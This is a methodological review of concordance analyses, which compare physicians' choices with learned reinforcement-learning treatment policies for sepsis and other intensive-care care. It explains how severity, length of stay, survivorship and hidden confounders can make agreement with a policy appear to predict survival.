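# Does agreement between a learned clinical policy and physicians' choices predict patient survival? Concordance analyses and their confounds

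## What a concordance analysis compares

A concordance analysis evaluates a treatment policy using the records of patients whom the policy never treated. A policy is a rule that maps what is known about a patient at a given time to a treatment choice. Researchers compute this rule from past hospital records, usually with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. They then compare the policy's recommendation for each patient with the treatment the physician gave, and check whether patients died less often when the two agreed. Physicians chose those treatments for their own reasons, so a lower death rate among the matching patients does not necessarily mean that the policy would save lives.

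The practice is most common in intensive care, especially for sepsis, but it has spread to feeding, sedation and breathing support. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, for instance, reports in its "Concordance analysis" section that patients who received the breathing support a model recommended later needed a mechanical ventilator less often.

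### Sepsis as a series of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. It accounts for more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Physicians give antibiotics and try to remove the source of the infection. They also have to keep up the patient's blood pressure, first with intravenous fluid and then, if fluid alone fails, with vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Patients who need vasopressors are in septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40 per cent of them die in hospital and that the right balance between fluid and vasopressors is still debated. Norepinephrine is usually the first vasopressor. Guidelines suggest adding a second, vasopressin,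 when the pressure responds poorly to norepinephrine, but trials offer little guidance on when to start it.

Intensive care units use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) to measure how sick a patient is. Each of six organ systems (heart and circulation, lungs, liver, kidneys, blood, and brain) gets 0 to 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients.

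A physician may change the fluid and vasopressor doses many times during one stay, but the most important outcome, whether the patient survives, is known only at the end. The chart therefore doesn't show which decisions helped. There is also no agreed standard of good treatment for a model to copy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) gave the lack of a standard as their reason for preferring reinforcement learning, which can in principle learn a good strategy from examples of mediocre ones.

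### From hospital records to a policy

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) describe the usual setup in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They took 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the patient's state S summarizes 47 items such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The physician's action A is a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. Each dose is either none or in one of the four quartiles of the doses that physicians gave, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies.

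*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) still uses four-hour steps and 25 actions. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead used one-hour steps and a single yes-or-no action, whether to start vasopressin.

The value of a policy π is the average total reward patients would collect if π chose their treatment. Many algorithms learn a policy by estimating Q(s, a), the expected total reward after giving treatment a in state s and choosing the best treatments from then on. They start with a guess and revise it, record by record, until each Q(s, a) roughly equals the immediate reward plus the best Q available in the next state, slightly discounted because it lies in the future. The learned policy π(s) is then the treatment with the highest Q in state s. The algorithms use only stored data, and no patient receives treatment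 on the policy's advice.

### What counts as agreement

Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which patients count as having been treated according to the policy. In an invented example, the policy recommends 250 mL of fluid for a patient at each of four time steps, and the physician gives 500, 250, 0 and 250 mL.

The simplest measure is whether the two choices match at each step. Matches can be exact when there are 25 discrete actions, but continuous doses require a tolerance. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) counts a match when the distance between the two doses is below a fixed threshold, and reports the share of steps that match. For the invented patient, the choices match at two of the four steps.

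A second measure is the dose gap, which is the dose given minus the dose recommended, averaged over the stay. Researchers at Imperial College London plotted mortality against this average for the AI Clinician, a sepsis system they developed. In this example, the gaps are +250, 0, −250 and 0 mL, which average to zero. The patient is therefore plotted as if the physician had always followed the policy, even though the physician departed from it half the time.

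Summing absolute gaps removes the cancellation and gives a total of 500 mL for this patient. But the sum grows with every extra day in intensive care, so long stays look like disagreement. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, avoid this by using an average. They divide the absolute gap for each drug in each hour by the largest recorded dose of that drug, average over all drugs and hours, and subtract the result from one, so a score of 1 means identical dosing throughout. In the sepsis study, Tan and colleagues average a distance in dose levels, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared fluid and vasopressor differences. On that scale, the step from no vasopressor to the lowest quartile counts as much as the step from the third quartile to the highest, although the amounts of drug may differ greatly.

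The strictest version requires agreement at every step of the stay, and it is the only version in which a matching patient has received the policy's treatment from start to finish. The invented patient does not meet this standard, and neither do most real patients. If physicians matched a policy 60 per cent of the time, independently at each step, they would match it throughout a 13-step stay (the average in the data of Gottesman and colleagues) about once in 770 cases.

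Some studies measure concordance at a single decision. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* counts a patient as concordant if the first breathing device was the one the model recommended, whatever happened afterwards. Kalimouttou and colleagues assessed agreement every hour, so a patient's treatment could match the rule for most of a stay but differ on when to start vasopressin. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and physicians started it at some point, only 338 (14 per cent) had the same recommended and actual starting hour.

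Other measures select patients by outcome first and then assess agreement. *medR* (2026) scores policies by how often they agree with physicians among survivors. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) draws equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, ranks them by the gap between the physician's dose and the policy's, and counts the survivors in the top half. The printed procedure sorts by the signed difference, which would put the largest overdoses relative to the policy first. The top half is meant to hold the closest matches, which requires sorting by the absolute difference.

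### Two different death rates

Whatever the measure, the analysis yields a death rate among patients whose treatment agreed with the policy. Write Y = 1 for a patient who dies and Y = 0 for one who survives. For a single decision, that rate is

E[Y | A = π(S)],

the average of Y among patients whose treatment A equals the recommendation π(S). Anyone with the records can compute it by counting.

The figure that would justify using the policy is a different one:

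E[Y^π],

the average of Y if every patient, including those whom physicians treated otherwise, had received the recommended treatment. Y^π is a counterfactual, an outcome under a decision that in many cases nobody made.

If 40 out of 100 patients got the recommended dose and 6 of them died, the death rate among patients treated as the policy recommends is 15 per cent. The death rate if all 100 had got the recommended dose also depends on how many of the other 60 would have died on it, which the records don't show. If none would have died, the rate is 6 per cent, and if all would have died, it is 66 per cent. Narrowing that range requires assumptions beyond the records.

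The gap between the two quantities is even wider with repeated decisions, because each dose affects the patient's state at the next decision. E[Y^π] describes patients treated under the policy from the first step. In a real stay, the patient's state at the fifth step depends partly on the physicians' four earlier choices, and the patient might never have reached that state under the policy. Agreement at the fifth step is therefore evidence about that one choice at most.

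### When the first rate reveals the second

Researchers can estimate E[Y^π] from the records if three conditions hold. One is that the state S includes every cause that treatment and death share. Among patients with the same S, those who got the recommended treatment must not differ in prognosis from those who did not. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm this, and that someone who knows the disease has to argue for it. That argument is hard to make in sepsis. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use the vasopressin study as the example in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, and point out that the study's model had no information on the choice of antibiotics, culture results or whether physicians had controlled the source of infection.

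Even complete measurements are not enough if information is lost when they are summarised. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the state, and learned a sepsis policy. They repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters agreement fell to about 14 per cent. There may therefore be no single learned policy to compare with physicians' choices, and the same patient can be classed as concordant in one run of the algorithm and discordant in another.

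The second condition is overlap, which means that in every state that occurs, physicians must sometimes have given the treatment the policy recommends. In symbols, P(A = π(s) | S = s) > 0. As Gottesman and colleagues put it, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included almost no such patients who went untreated, so nothing contradicted the idea that leaving them alone would work better.

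Clinicians' habits leave many such gaps in the records. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that physicians gave no vasopressor about 85 per cent of the time, so the 20 actions that include one make up only the remaining 15 per cent. In tube feeding, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, defined 64 combinations of calories, protein and water, but found only 51 of them in the records. Even a combination that appears in the records may never occur in the state where the policy recommends it.

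Third, the state must describe the patient just before the decision, and the outcome must come after it. Fixed time steps can break this rule without anyone noticing. A common precaution is to pair each treatment with measurements from the preceding interval, so that the state includes no measurement taken after the treatment. But if a patient's blood sugar jumps at 1:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 1:20, both within one four-hour interval, the processed data make the insulin appear to respond to the earlier, normal reading, and the jump appears to follow the insulin. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in over 70 per cent of the pairs of glucose measurement and insulin change that fell within the same interval. The same reversal could happen with a drop in blood pressure and the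 vasopressor given to treat it.

If all three conditions hold, then for a single decision

E[Y^π] = Σ_s P(S = s) × E[Y | S = s, A = π(s)].

In words: take the death rate among matching patients in each state, and average over the states of all patients. The raw concordance figure averages the same death rates over a different population:

E[Y | A = π(S)] = Σ_s P(S = s | A = π(S)) × E[Y | S = s, A = π(s)].

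The death rate among patients whose treatment matched the policy reflects only those patients' mix of states. Even with perfect data, it equals the death rate expected from treating all patients under the policy only if the chance of agreement is unrelated, across states, to the risk of death under the policy. The two rates differ, for example, if physicians agree with the policy more often when patients are less sick. For a whole hospital stay, the conditions must hold at every step, and the calculation must follow the sequence of states and doses.

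### Why researchers make the comparison anyway

Concordance analysis is attractive mainly because it needs no experiment. A policy that might be harmful cannot simply be tried on patients, and few policies ever are. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind of learning from 2016 to 2026 and found that 45 tested their models only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people. Other methods that use past records are also harder to explain. Gottesman and colleagues observe that researchers turn to direct comparisons partly because the formal statistical methods are mathematically demanding. Romero-Hernández and Camara chose their agreement score as a simple, interpretable measure because there was no provably accurate model of what would have happened otherwise.

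A concordance analysis also uses actual deaths, and readers can follow the result without knowing statistics. A simulated mortality figure, such as the one that *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* reports beside its concordance rate, depends on a model's predictions of how patients would have fared. Romero-Hernández and Camara could rank two sedation policies using concordance. Closer agreement with a policy trained only to reduce pain went with higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with one trained to reduce both pain and death went with lower mortality (−0.316).

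Like E[Y | A = π(S)], those correlations describe patients whom physicians treated as they saw fit. Researchers who use the method often know this. In *DeepEN*, Tan and colleagues call plots of mortality against disagreement intuitive, but acknowledge in the same sentence that the patients whose treatment differed least from the policy's recommendation may have been healthier to begin with.

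## Mortality plotted against the gap between given and recommended dose

Plots of patients' outcomes against disagreement with a learned policy go back at least to April 2017. In an early example that concerned ventilators rather than sepsis, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for taking patients off mechanical ventilation. Every ten minutes it recommended whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. The team then sorted 664 admissions not used in training into six groups by how often the physicians had departed from the policy. Where the physicians and the policy agreed completely, no patient had to be reintubated after coming off the ventilator. Reintubations generally became more common as disagreement grew, and in the group with the most disagreement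 the count of intubations reached seven.

This comparison excludes deaths because Prasad and colleagues had removed admissions that did not end in a successful discharge. They reasoned that a better way of ending ventilation would probably not have saved those patients. The result is also partly circular, because reintubation is both the bad outcome and one of the actions compared in the agreement score. A policy trained to avoid reintubation will seldom recommend it, so when a patient needed it, the physicians' choice will usually have differed from the policy's at least at that step. Prasad and colleagues wrote that a fair evaluation would have to correct for bias from the timing of interventions.

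### The first sepsis curves

A month later, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) plotted the curve for sepsis drugs in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. They used data from 17,898 MIMIC-III patients and held out about a fifth for testing. For every four-hour step, they calculated the difference between the recommended and given doses and recorded whether the patient eventually died in hospital. They then grouped the steps by this difference and plotted each group's mortality. The records covered up to 72 hours per patient, so one patient could supply about 18 points, all with the same outcome. Mortality was low where the doses coincided, which the team interpreted as "indicating the validity of the learned policy."

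The team trained two neural networks, one on the patients' measurements directly and one on a compressed version of them. The second network's curve for fluids was an exception to the pattern, because mortality fell as the gap between given and recommended dose widened. The team concluded that this network had learned a weaker fluid policy. Yet it did best on the paper's other measure, a statistical estimate of each policy's value converted into a death rate. The estimated death rate was 11.2 per cent for the second network, 12.8 per cent for the first and 13.9 per cent for the physicians.

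In November 2017, most of the same researchers split the curve by severity in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. At steps where patients had SOFA scores from 5 to 15, mortality was low at a gap of zero and rose on either side. Above 15, mortality was not lowest at zero. The researchers left out the curve for scores under 5 because few of those patients died and mortality hardly varied with the dose. The pattern appeared in one of the three severity bands. They suggested that physicians might not want to rely on the model for the sickest patients, and attributed its poor performance there to scarce data and the difficulty of learning a good policy for them.

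### The AI Clinician

The best-known dose-gap curve comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, October 2018). The team developed their policy on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals in a separate American database run by Philips, a medical device company. They used 48 variables to sort patients' conditions into 750 states, and kept the usual four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The policy could choose only treatments that physicians had given fairly often in the same state. It gained 100 points for each patient alive after 90 days and lost 100 for each who had died. The team built 500 versions and selected one by its estimated value. The Philips data lacked 90-day survival, so the test used hospital mortality,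 which was 16.4 per cent.

The team also removed patients from whom physicians appeared to have withdrawn treatment, since those decisions were no longer meant to keep the patient alive. These were patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours of it. This rule depends on the outcome, because a patient who came off vasopressors at the same point and lived stayed in the data.

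The paper's main evidence was a statistical estimate of the policy's value. It presents the dose-gap curves as further validation and cites Prasad's ventilation study as precedent. One curve plots mortality against each patient's average gap for fluids, and the other does the same for vasopressors. Mortality was lowest where the average gap was smallest, and it rose with both excess and deficit. The shaded band around each curve shows the standard error, which reflects chance variation between samples of patients. It does not account for the possibility that patients with gaps near zero were healthier from the start.

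Physicians gave doses very close to the recommended ones 58 per cent of the time for vasopressors and about 36 per cent of the time for fluids. For vasopressors, "very close" meant within 0.02 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute or within 10 per cent, whichever was smaller. When vasopressor doses differed, physicians gave less than the policy recommended in three cases out of four.

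### What the 58 per cent consisted of

A physician who gives no vasopressor when the policy recommends none counts as agreeing with it. If the published figures share a denominator, this kind of agreement makes up at least 53 of the 58 percentage points. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy recommended them 30 per cent of the time. Physicians therefore gave none 83 per cent of the time, and the policy recommended none 70 per cent of the time. These shares add up to 153 per cent, so they must overlap at least 53 per cent of the time.

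The same arithmetic limits every other combination. Agreement to give none cannot exceed the 58 per cent total, which leaves these ranges:

| Share of time | Policy advised none | Policy advised a vasopressor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician gave none | 53–58% | 25–30% | 83% |
| Physician gave a vasopressor | 12–17% | 0–5% | 17% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The policy and physicians agreed on giving a vasopressor, at any dose, at no more than 5 per cent of time steps. Physicians gave one at 17 per cent of time steps, so at no less than 12 per cent they gave one when the policy advised none. The overall agreement is also no better than chance. A rule that advised vasopressors at a random 30 per cent of time steps would agree with physicians on giving none 0.83 × 0.70 = 58 per cent of the time.

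The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Doses differed 42 per cent of the time, and physicians gave more than the policy recommended in a quarter of those cases, or 10.5 per cent of the total. The table implies at least 12 per cent. Rounding may explain part of the difference, or the percentages may cover slightly different sets of steps. A shift of one or two percentage points would not change the overall pattern.

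About 70 per cent of the test patients received no vasopressor at any point in the recorded period. Their average gap is zero if the policy never recommended one and negative if it did, so none of them can appear on the right-hand side of the vasopressor plot, where the dose given exceeded the recommendation. Everyone there belongs to the 30 per cent whose physicians had decided that they needed the drug. The part of the curve where mortality is lowest probably consists largely of patients who received no vasopressor and for whom the policy recommended none. Comparing the two regions therefore means comparing patients on a drug for failing blood pressure with patients who mostly managed without it.

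### How the university presented it

Wighton's article for Imperial College's press office, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, quotes Aldo Faisal, a senior author, as saying that patients "had a better chance of survival" when the doctor's decision matched the system's recommendation. This accurately describes the curve, but the headline also suggests that the system itself could improve survival.

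The release also stated that the system's decision matched or was better than the doctor's 98 per cent of the time. By the paper's measure of closeness, fluid doses matched only 36 per cent of the time, so both doses can't have matched more often than that. On this measure, the physician gave a different treatment and the system's choice was counted as better in at least 62 per cent of decisions. The patients in those cases did not receive the system's choice, so only a model's estimate could have ranked it above the physician's. The release did mention that the researchers hoped to test the system in British intensive care units.

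### Cancelling doses and diverging curves

Within months, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) questioned the policy, its evaluation (including the high estimated value of giving no drugs at all) and the quality of the Philips data. It also pointed out that the dose-gap curves had different shapes in the two databases. The system's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

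The reply gave three explanations for the curves' different shapes. First, the MIMIC-III patients came from the same hospital as the training data, so better performance was expected there. Second, there were far fewer of them (3,417, against 80,257 in the Philips data, by the reply's count), which made their curves noisier and left few patients at the extremes. Third, doctors do not know whether giving too little fluid does harm. The reply cited CLASSIC, a randomised trial in septic shock whose patient-centred outcomes all pointed towards a benefit from restricting fluid.

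The first two explanations are reasonable, but they concern how well the curve can be measured and leave open what it means. The third is in tension with the 2018 paper, which reported rising mortality among patients who received less fluid than the policy recommended. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because a shortfall against the policy differs from the fluid restriction tested in the trial. Still, if giving less fluid may be harmless or even helpful, something other than the lower dose may explain why those patients died more often.

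Komorowski and colleagues then acknowledged "important inherent limitations" of the figure. When doses are averaged, one litre too much cancels one litre too little, so a patient who received both counts as having matched the policy. The problem mainly affects fluids, because a patient who never received a vasopressor can have a deficit but no excess to cancel it.

They redrew the plots using each patient's total absolute difference and wrote that this "gives a different picture," but did not discuss what it implied for the original claim. An absolute difference is never negative, so the new plot has no left-hand side. It can show a slope but not a V, and it cannot distinguish patients who received too much from those who received too little. The per-step curves of 2017 avoid both the cancelling and this loss of direction, but they count each patient many times and place the same patient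 in several groups.

The exchange also covered which patients to include. Jeter and colleagues had rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of 15 hours while their version of the policy advised no treatment. The developers objected that this was a different model, trained on a fraction of the data, and that one hand-picked patient proved nothing. They added that the patient's own physicians had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, which suggested unusual circumstances. They also defended including patients who never received vasopressors, since deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest decisions in medicine. That is a good reason to train a policy on such patients, but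 a group like Jeter's has an advantage for the dose-gap curve because it leaves out the patients who account for much of the agreement on a dose of zero.

In their reply, the developers reported that physicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, to show that the policy did not recommend exotic treatments. In the other 237 states, at most 5 per cent of decisions matched the recommendation, so any evidence about the policy's advice there comes from a small minority of decisions.

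The developers did not claim that the curves were conclusive. In the 2018 paper they had already called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials, using real-time data. In the reply they described the system as "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device that recommends doses directly, and repeated that it needed further development and prospective testing.

### From supporting evidence to a standard

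By then Gottesman and colleagues had drawn similar curves for random and no-treatment policies, but researchers kept using the plot and applied it to other treatments. *Reinforcement learning assisted oxygen therapy for COVID-19 patients under intensive care* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy to set the oxygen flow for 1,372 patients in New York. It averaged the gap over each patient's stay, as the AI Clinician study had, and reported in almost the same words that mortality was lowest where physicians' flow rate matched the recommendation. At the smallest gap, 1.7 per cent of patients died within seven days.

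In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues used a survival model to estimate seven-day mortality at 5.37 per cent if everyone received the recommended flow and 7.94 per cent under the physicians. Mortality among the best-matching patients was less than a third of the 5.37 per cent estimate, a difference of more than 3.5 percentage points. A concordance analysis can confuse these two death rates, the first of which approximates E[Y | A = π(S)] and the second E[Y^π]. It is also unclear whether the curve shows real deaths, since the text calls the plotted mortality observed and the caption calls it estimated.

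More recent studies use the shape of the curve to judge whether a model has learned anything. *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a group of cooperating policies on 30,440 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and checked them on 4,390 patients from Amsterdam. The policies covered fluids, vasopressors, anaesthetics, painkillers, diuretics and dialysis. The paper states that an effective policy should ideally produce a U or V centred at zero. A simpler model produced no V for any treatment, which the paper interprets as a failure to learn properly, while the paper's own model came closest to the desired shape. Dialysis is either on or off, so the gap has only three possible values and even a perfect V would consist of three points.

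They describe the ideal curve as one in which the policy agrees with physicians on doses associated with low mortality and departs further from them as mortality rises. A model could produce this curve by recognising which patients were likely to die and recommending an unusual treatment for them, whether or not it would help.

The plot was still in use in 2025, in the tube-feeding study *DeepEN* and in *medDreamer*, a sepsis system by Xu, Perera and colleagues. In 2026 Romero-Hernández and Camara made the same comparison for sedation but reported it as a correlation. Xu and colleagues trained their policy on both real records and simulated patient histories, using data from 21,233 patients. They write that "a good policy should be a v-shape," and found one among patients with low and medium SOFA scores and among all patients together. The shape did not hold at scores of 15 and above, much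 as in 2017. In that group *medDreamer*'s policy never recommended more vasopressor than physicians had given, so one side of the vasopressor curve had no data.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the V may be missing because treating the sickest patients is complex and current practice for them is known to be poor. The 2017 team was more cautious about the same failure and advised against trusting the model for those patients. A year before *medDreamer*, the multi-organ study, which shares three of its authors, had instead treated a missing V as evidence against the rival model.

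## How severity, selection and survivorship produce the pattern

Patients whose treatment matches a policy can die less often even if the treatment does nothing. If a drug has no effect on survival, any difference in mortality between patients who got the recommended dose and those who did not must come from how they ended up in the two groups. This can happen in several ways, most of which involve no arithmetic error.

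### Sicker patients match less often

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients. Half are mildly ill, and 10 per cent of those die. The other half are severely ill, and 40 per cent of those die. Physicians give the dose the policy recommends to 80 per cent of the mildly ill patients and 20 per cent of the severely ill ones.

| Patients | Dose agreed with the policy | Dose disagreed |
|---|---|---|
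| Mild | 40 of 400 died (10%) | 10 of 100 died (10%) |
| Severe | 40 of 100 died (40%) | 160 of 400 died (40%) |
| All | 80 of 500 died (16%) | 170 of 500 died (34%) |

Mortality is 16 per cent with agreement and 34 per cent without, yet agreement makes no difference among the mild patients or among the severe ones. The gap arises because the patients whose doses agreed with the policy are mostly mild cases and the others are mostly severe. If the hospital adopted the policy for everyone, mortality would stay at 25 per cent.

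Even a harmful policy can look good in this hospital. If the recommended dose raised every patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, mortality among matching patients would be 21 per cent, still far below the 34 per cent among non-matching patients. The two groups would have equal mortality only if the recommended dose added 18 points.

Agreement tends to fall as patients get sicker. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, physicians seldom gave vasopressors unless the SOFA score was very high, and the learned policy was just as sparing. At the highest scores, physicians gave more, and the policy no longer resembled their practice. The policy and the physicians therefore agreed most about patients who needed little treatment.

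Severity can also produce both arms of a dose-gap curve, even when the drug has no effect. Suppose that neither the physicians nor the policy give the drug to the 500 mild patients. For each severe patient, the physicians and the policy independently choose no drug or 4 units with equal probability. Half of the severe patients then receive the recommended dose by chance, a quarter receive 4 units more and a quarter receive 4 units less. At a gap of zero there are 750 patients, of whom 150 (20 per cent) die. On each side there are 125 patients, all severe, of whom 40 per cent die. The plot is therefore a V centred on zero.

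The pattern arises because the gap between the physician's dose and the policy's dose can never exceed the larger of the two. A wide gap therefore requires at least one large dose, and both physicians and policies tend to choose large doses for patients who look ill. When both choose no dose, the gap is zero.

### Long stays rarely match throughout

Some analyses count patients as concordant only if every decision in their stay agreed with the policy. If each decision has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all decisions agree in 41 per cent of four-step stays (0.8⁴) but only 5.5 per cent of 13-step stays (0.8¹³). The concordant group therefore consists mainly of patients who had short stays.

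Suppose each physician decision has an 80 per cent chance of matching the policy, regardless of how long the patient stays. If 500 patients stay for four steps and 10 per cent of them die, while another 500 stay for 13 steps and 30 per cent die, about 232 patients receive treatment that matches the policy at every step. Of these, 12 per cent die, compared with 22 per cent of the rest. The difference comes entirely from length of stay, because the patients who stay longer die more often and have more steps at which a physician can disagree with the policy.

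Gottesman and colleagues found this selection in real records. In a test set of 3,855 patients, an average of 25 received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. These patients stayed for 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. The researchers also tried a policy that always chose the physicians' most common treatment for the patient's state, which is about as close to the physicians' choices as a fixed rule can get. Patients whose treatment fully matched this policy still stayed for only six steps on average.

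Short stays don't always favour the policy, because a stay can also end early in death. If the example's mortality figures are swapped, so that 30 per cent of short-stay patients and 10 per cent of long-stay patients die, mortality is 28 per cent among patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout and 18 per cent among the others. Average lengths of stay may not show which situation applies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* reports an average of 57.6 hours in intensive care for survivors and 58.8 for non-survivors, but the non-survivors' average could combine quick deaths with slow declines.

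Averaging the dose gap over each stay, as the AI Clinician study did, creates a different problem, because averages over a few steps vary more than averages over many. Suppose that at each step the physician gives one unit too much or one too little, at random. The average reaches an extreme only if every error goes in the same direction, which happens in one four-step stay out of eight but only one 13-step stay out of 4,096. Almost everyone at the ends of the curve therefore had a short stay. If 30 per cent of short-stay patients die and 10 per cent of long-stay patients do, mortality is 30 per cent at both ends and about 19 per cent near zero. Early deaths would count against the policy in an analysis of complete matches, but here they help produce its V-shaped mortality curve.

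In curves that pool time steps, like the sepsis curves of 2017, a 13-step stay adds 13 points and a four-step stay adds four. With the original figures (10 per cent mortality in short stays and 30 per cent in long ones), 20 per cent of patients die, but 25 per cent of the points are labelled as deaths. This favours the policy if physicians depart from it more often in long, complicated stays, because each of those patients then adds many points at wide gaps, but not if agreement is equally common in all stays. Error bands that treat the points as separate patients will also be too narrow, because one death may supply 13 points.

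Pooling steps across patients also makes it hard to tell whether the disagreement or the decline came first. For example, two patients might have 13 steps each. One matches the policy throughout and survives. The other matches for ten steps and then deteriorates beyond rescue, and the physicians raise the dose for the last three. When the steps are pooled, 10 of the 23 matching steps and all three non-matching steps come from the patient who died. The physicians departed from the policy because that patient was already dying, and the higher dose did not contribute to the death.

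### Patients who die before the rule applies

Agreement can also be possible only for patients who survive long enough. Suppose a policy says to start a drug at hour six, and 100 of 1,000 patients die before then. Physicians follow the policy for half of the remaining 900, and 20 per cent of patients die in each half. The apparent link between agreement and survival then depends on whether the analyst counts the 100 early deaths as agreement, counts them as disagreement or excludes them.

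| Early deaths counted as | Mortality among followers | Mortality among non-followers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-followers | 90 of 450 (20%) | 190 of 550 (34.5%) |
| Followers | 190 of 550 (34.5%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| Neither | 90 of 450 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |

Leaving out the 100 patients gives the correct comparison here, but only for patients who are still alive at hour six. Either of the first two choices can sound reasonable. The 100 patients never received the drug at hour six, which suggests that they did not follow the rule, but their physicians also never broke it.

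Counting the early deaths as non-followers produces immortal time bias, because patients had to survive six hours to count as followers. Yates, Parks and Dodd (2025), in *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection*, describe the error as treating people who got an intervention because they survived as if they had survived because of it. They note that the error is small when patients usually receive the treatment before most deaths occur. Studies of acute infection are especially prone to it because many patients die early.

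Yates and colleagues give the example of a study of patients with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, some of whom had a whole-body scan to look for deep infection. In the simple comparison, the scanned patients had a hazard ratio of 0.50, meaning that they died at half the rate of the others. When the researchers counted each patient as unscanned until the scan, the ratio was 1.00, and the apparent benefit disappeared. Yates and colleagues also built a tool that simulates how large a benefit the timing error alone would create for a treatment with no effect, and for this study it gave a ratio of 0.60.

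The tool did worse on a study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. It predicted an apparent ratio of 0.49, but the simple analysis had found 1.04, close to the results of later randomised trials, which showed no benefit. The tool's predictions hold only if no other bias is present, and in this study another bias probably pushed the estimate the other way, perhaps because physicians gave the drug to sicker patients. Two large biases can cancel, so a study with a flat dose-gap curve may still be biased.

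Yates and colleagues recommend either letting a patient's treatment status change over time, as in the corrected scan analysis, or starting follow-up at the same point for everyone. Both approaches remove this error.

### A policy that learns from the same hidden signs

The first example applies to any policy, whatever its source. A learned policy is more closely connected to the result because the algorithm searches past records for treatments associated with survival. If physicians choose treatments partly by signs that nobody records, the policy also picks up the effect of those signs.

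Consider 1,000 patients whose charts are identical, and a drug that again has no effect. At the bedside, half look well and half look ill, perhaps because of the colour of their skin or how they respond to questions. Of those who look well, 10 per cent die and physicians give the drug to 20 per cent. Of those who look ill, 40 per cent die and physicians give it to 80 per cent.

In the charts, 34 per cent of treated patients died, compared with 16 per cent of untreated patients. A learning algorithm trained to maximise survival will therefore recommend withholding the drug. An algorithm that copies what was done for most survivors will recommend the same, because 420 of the 750 survivors went untreated. The patients whose physicians "agreed" with this policy are the untreated ones, so mortality is 16 per cent with agreement and 34 per cent without it, as in the first example. This time, adjusting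 for recorded severity can't remove the difference, because every patient has the same chart.

The bias may be reversed in a different recorded state. Physicians may withhold a drug from patients they expect to die regardless of treatment, which makes the drug look beneficial, so the policy will recommend it. In each state, the policy tends to recommend whatever physicians gave the patients who looked healthier to them.

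For a single decision, the algebra makes agreement look good in the training data. If the policy chooses the treatment with the lowest recorded death rate in each state,

π(s) = the treatment a with the smallest E[Y | S = s, A = a],

then in every state

E[Y | S = s, A = π(s)] ≤ E[Y | S = s, A ≠ π(s)].

The right-hand side is an average over the other treatments, each of which has a death rate at least as high as that of the treatment the policy chooses. Patients whose treatment matches the policy therefore cannot have a higher death rate than the others in the same state, whether or not any treatment works. For policies that cover a whole hospital stay, the algorithm must also estimate what follows each decision, but it searches for the same kind of association.

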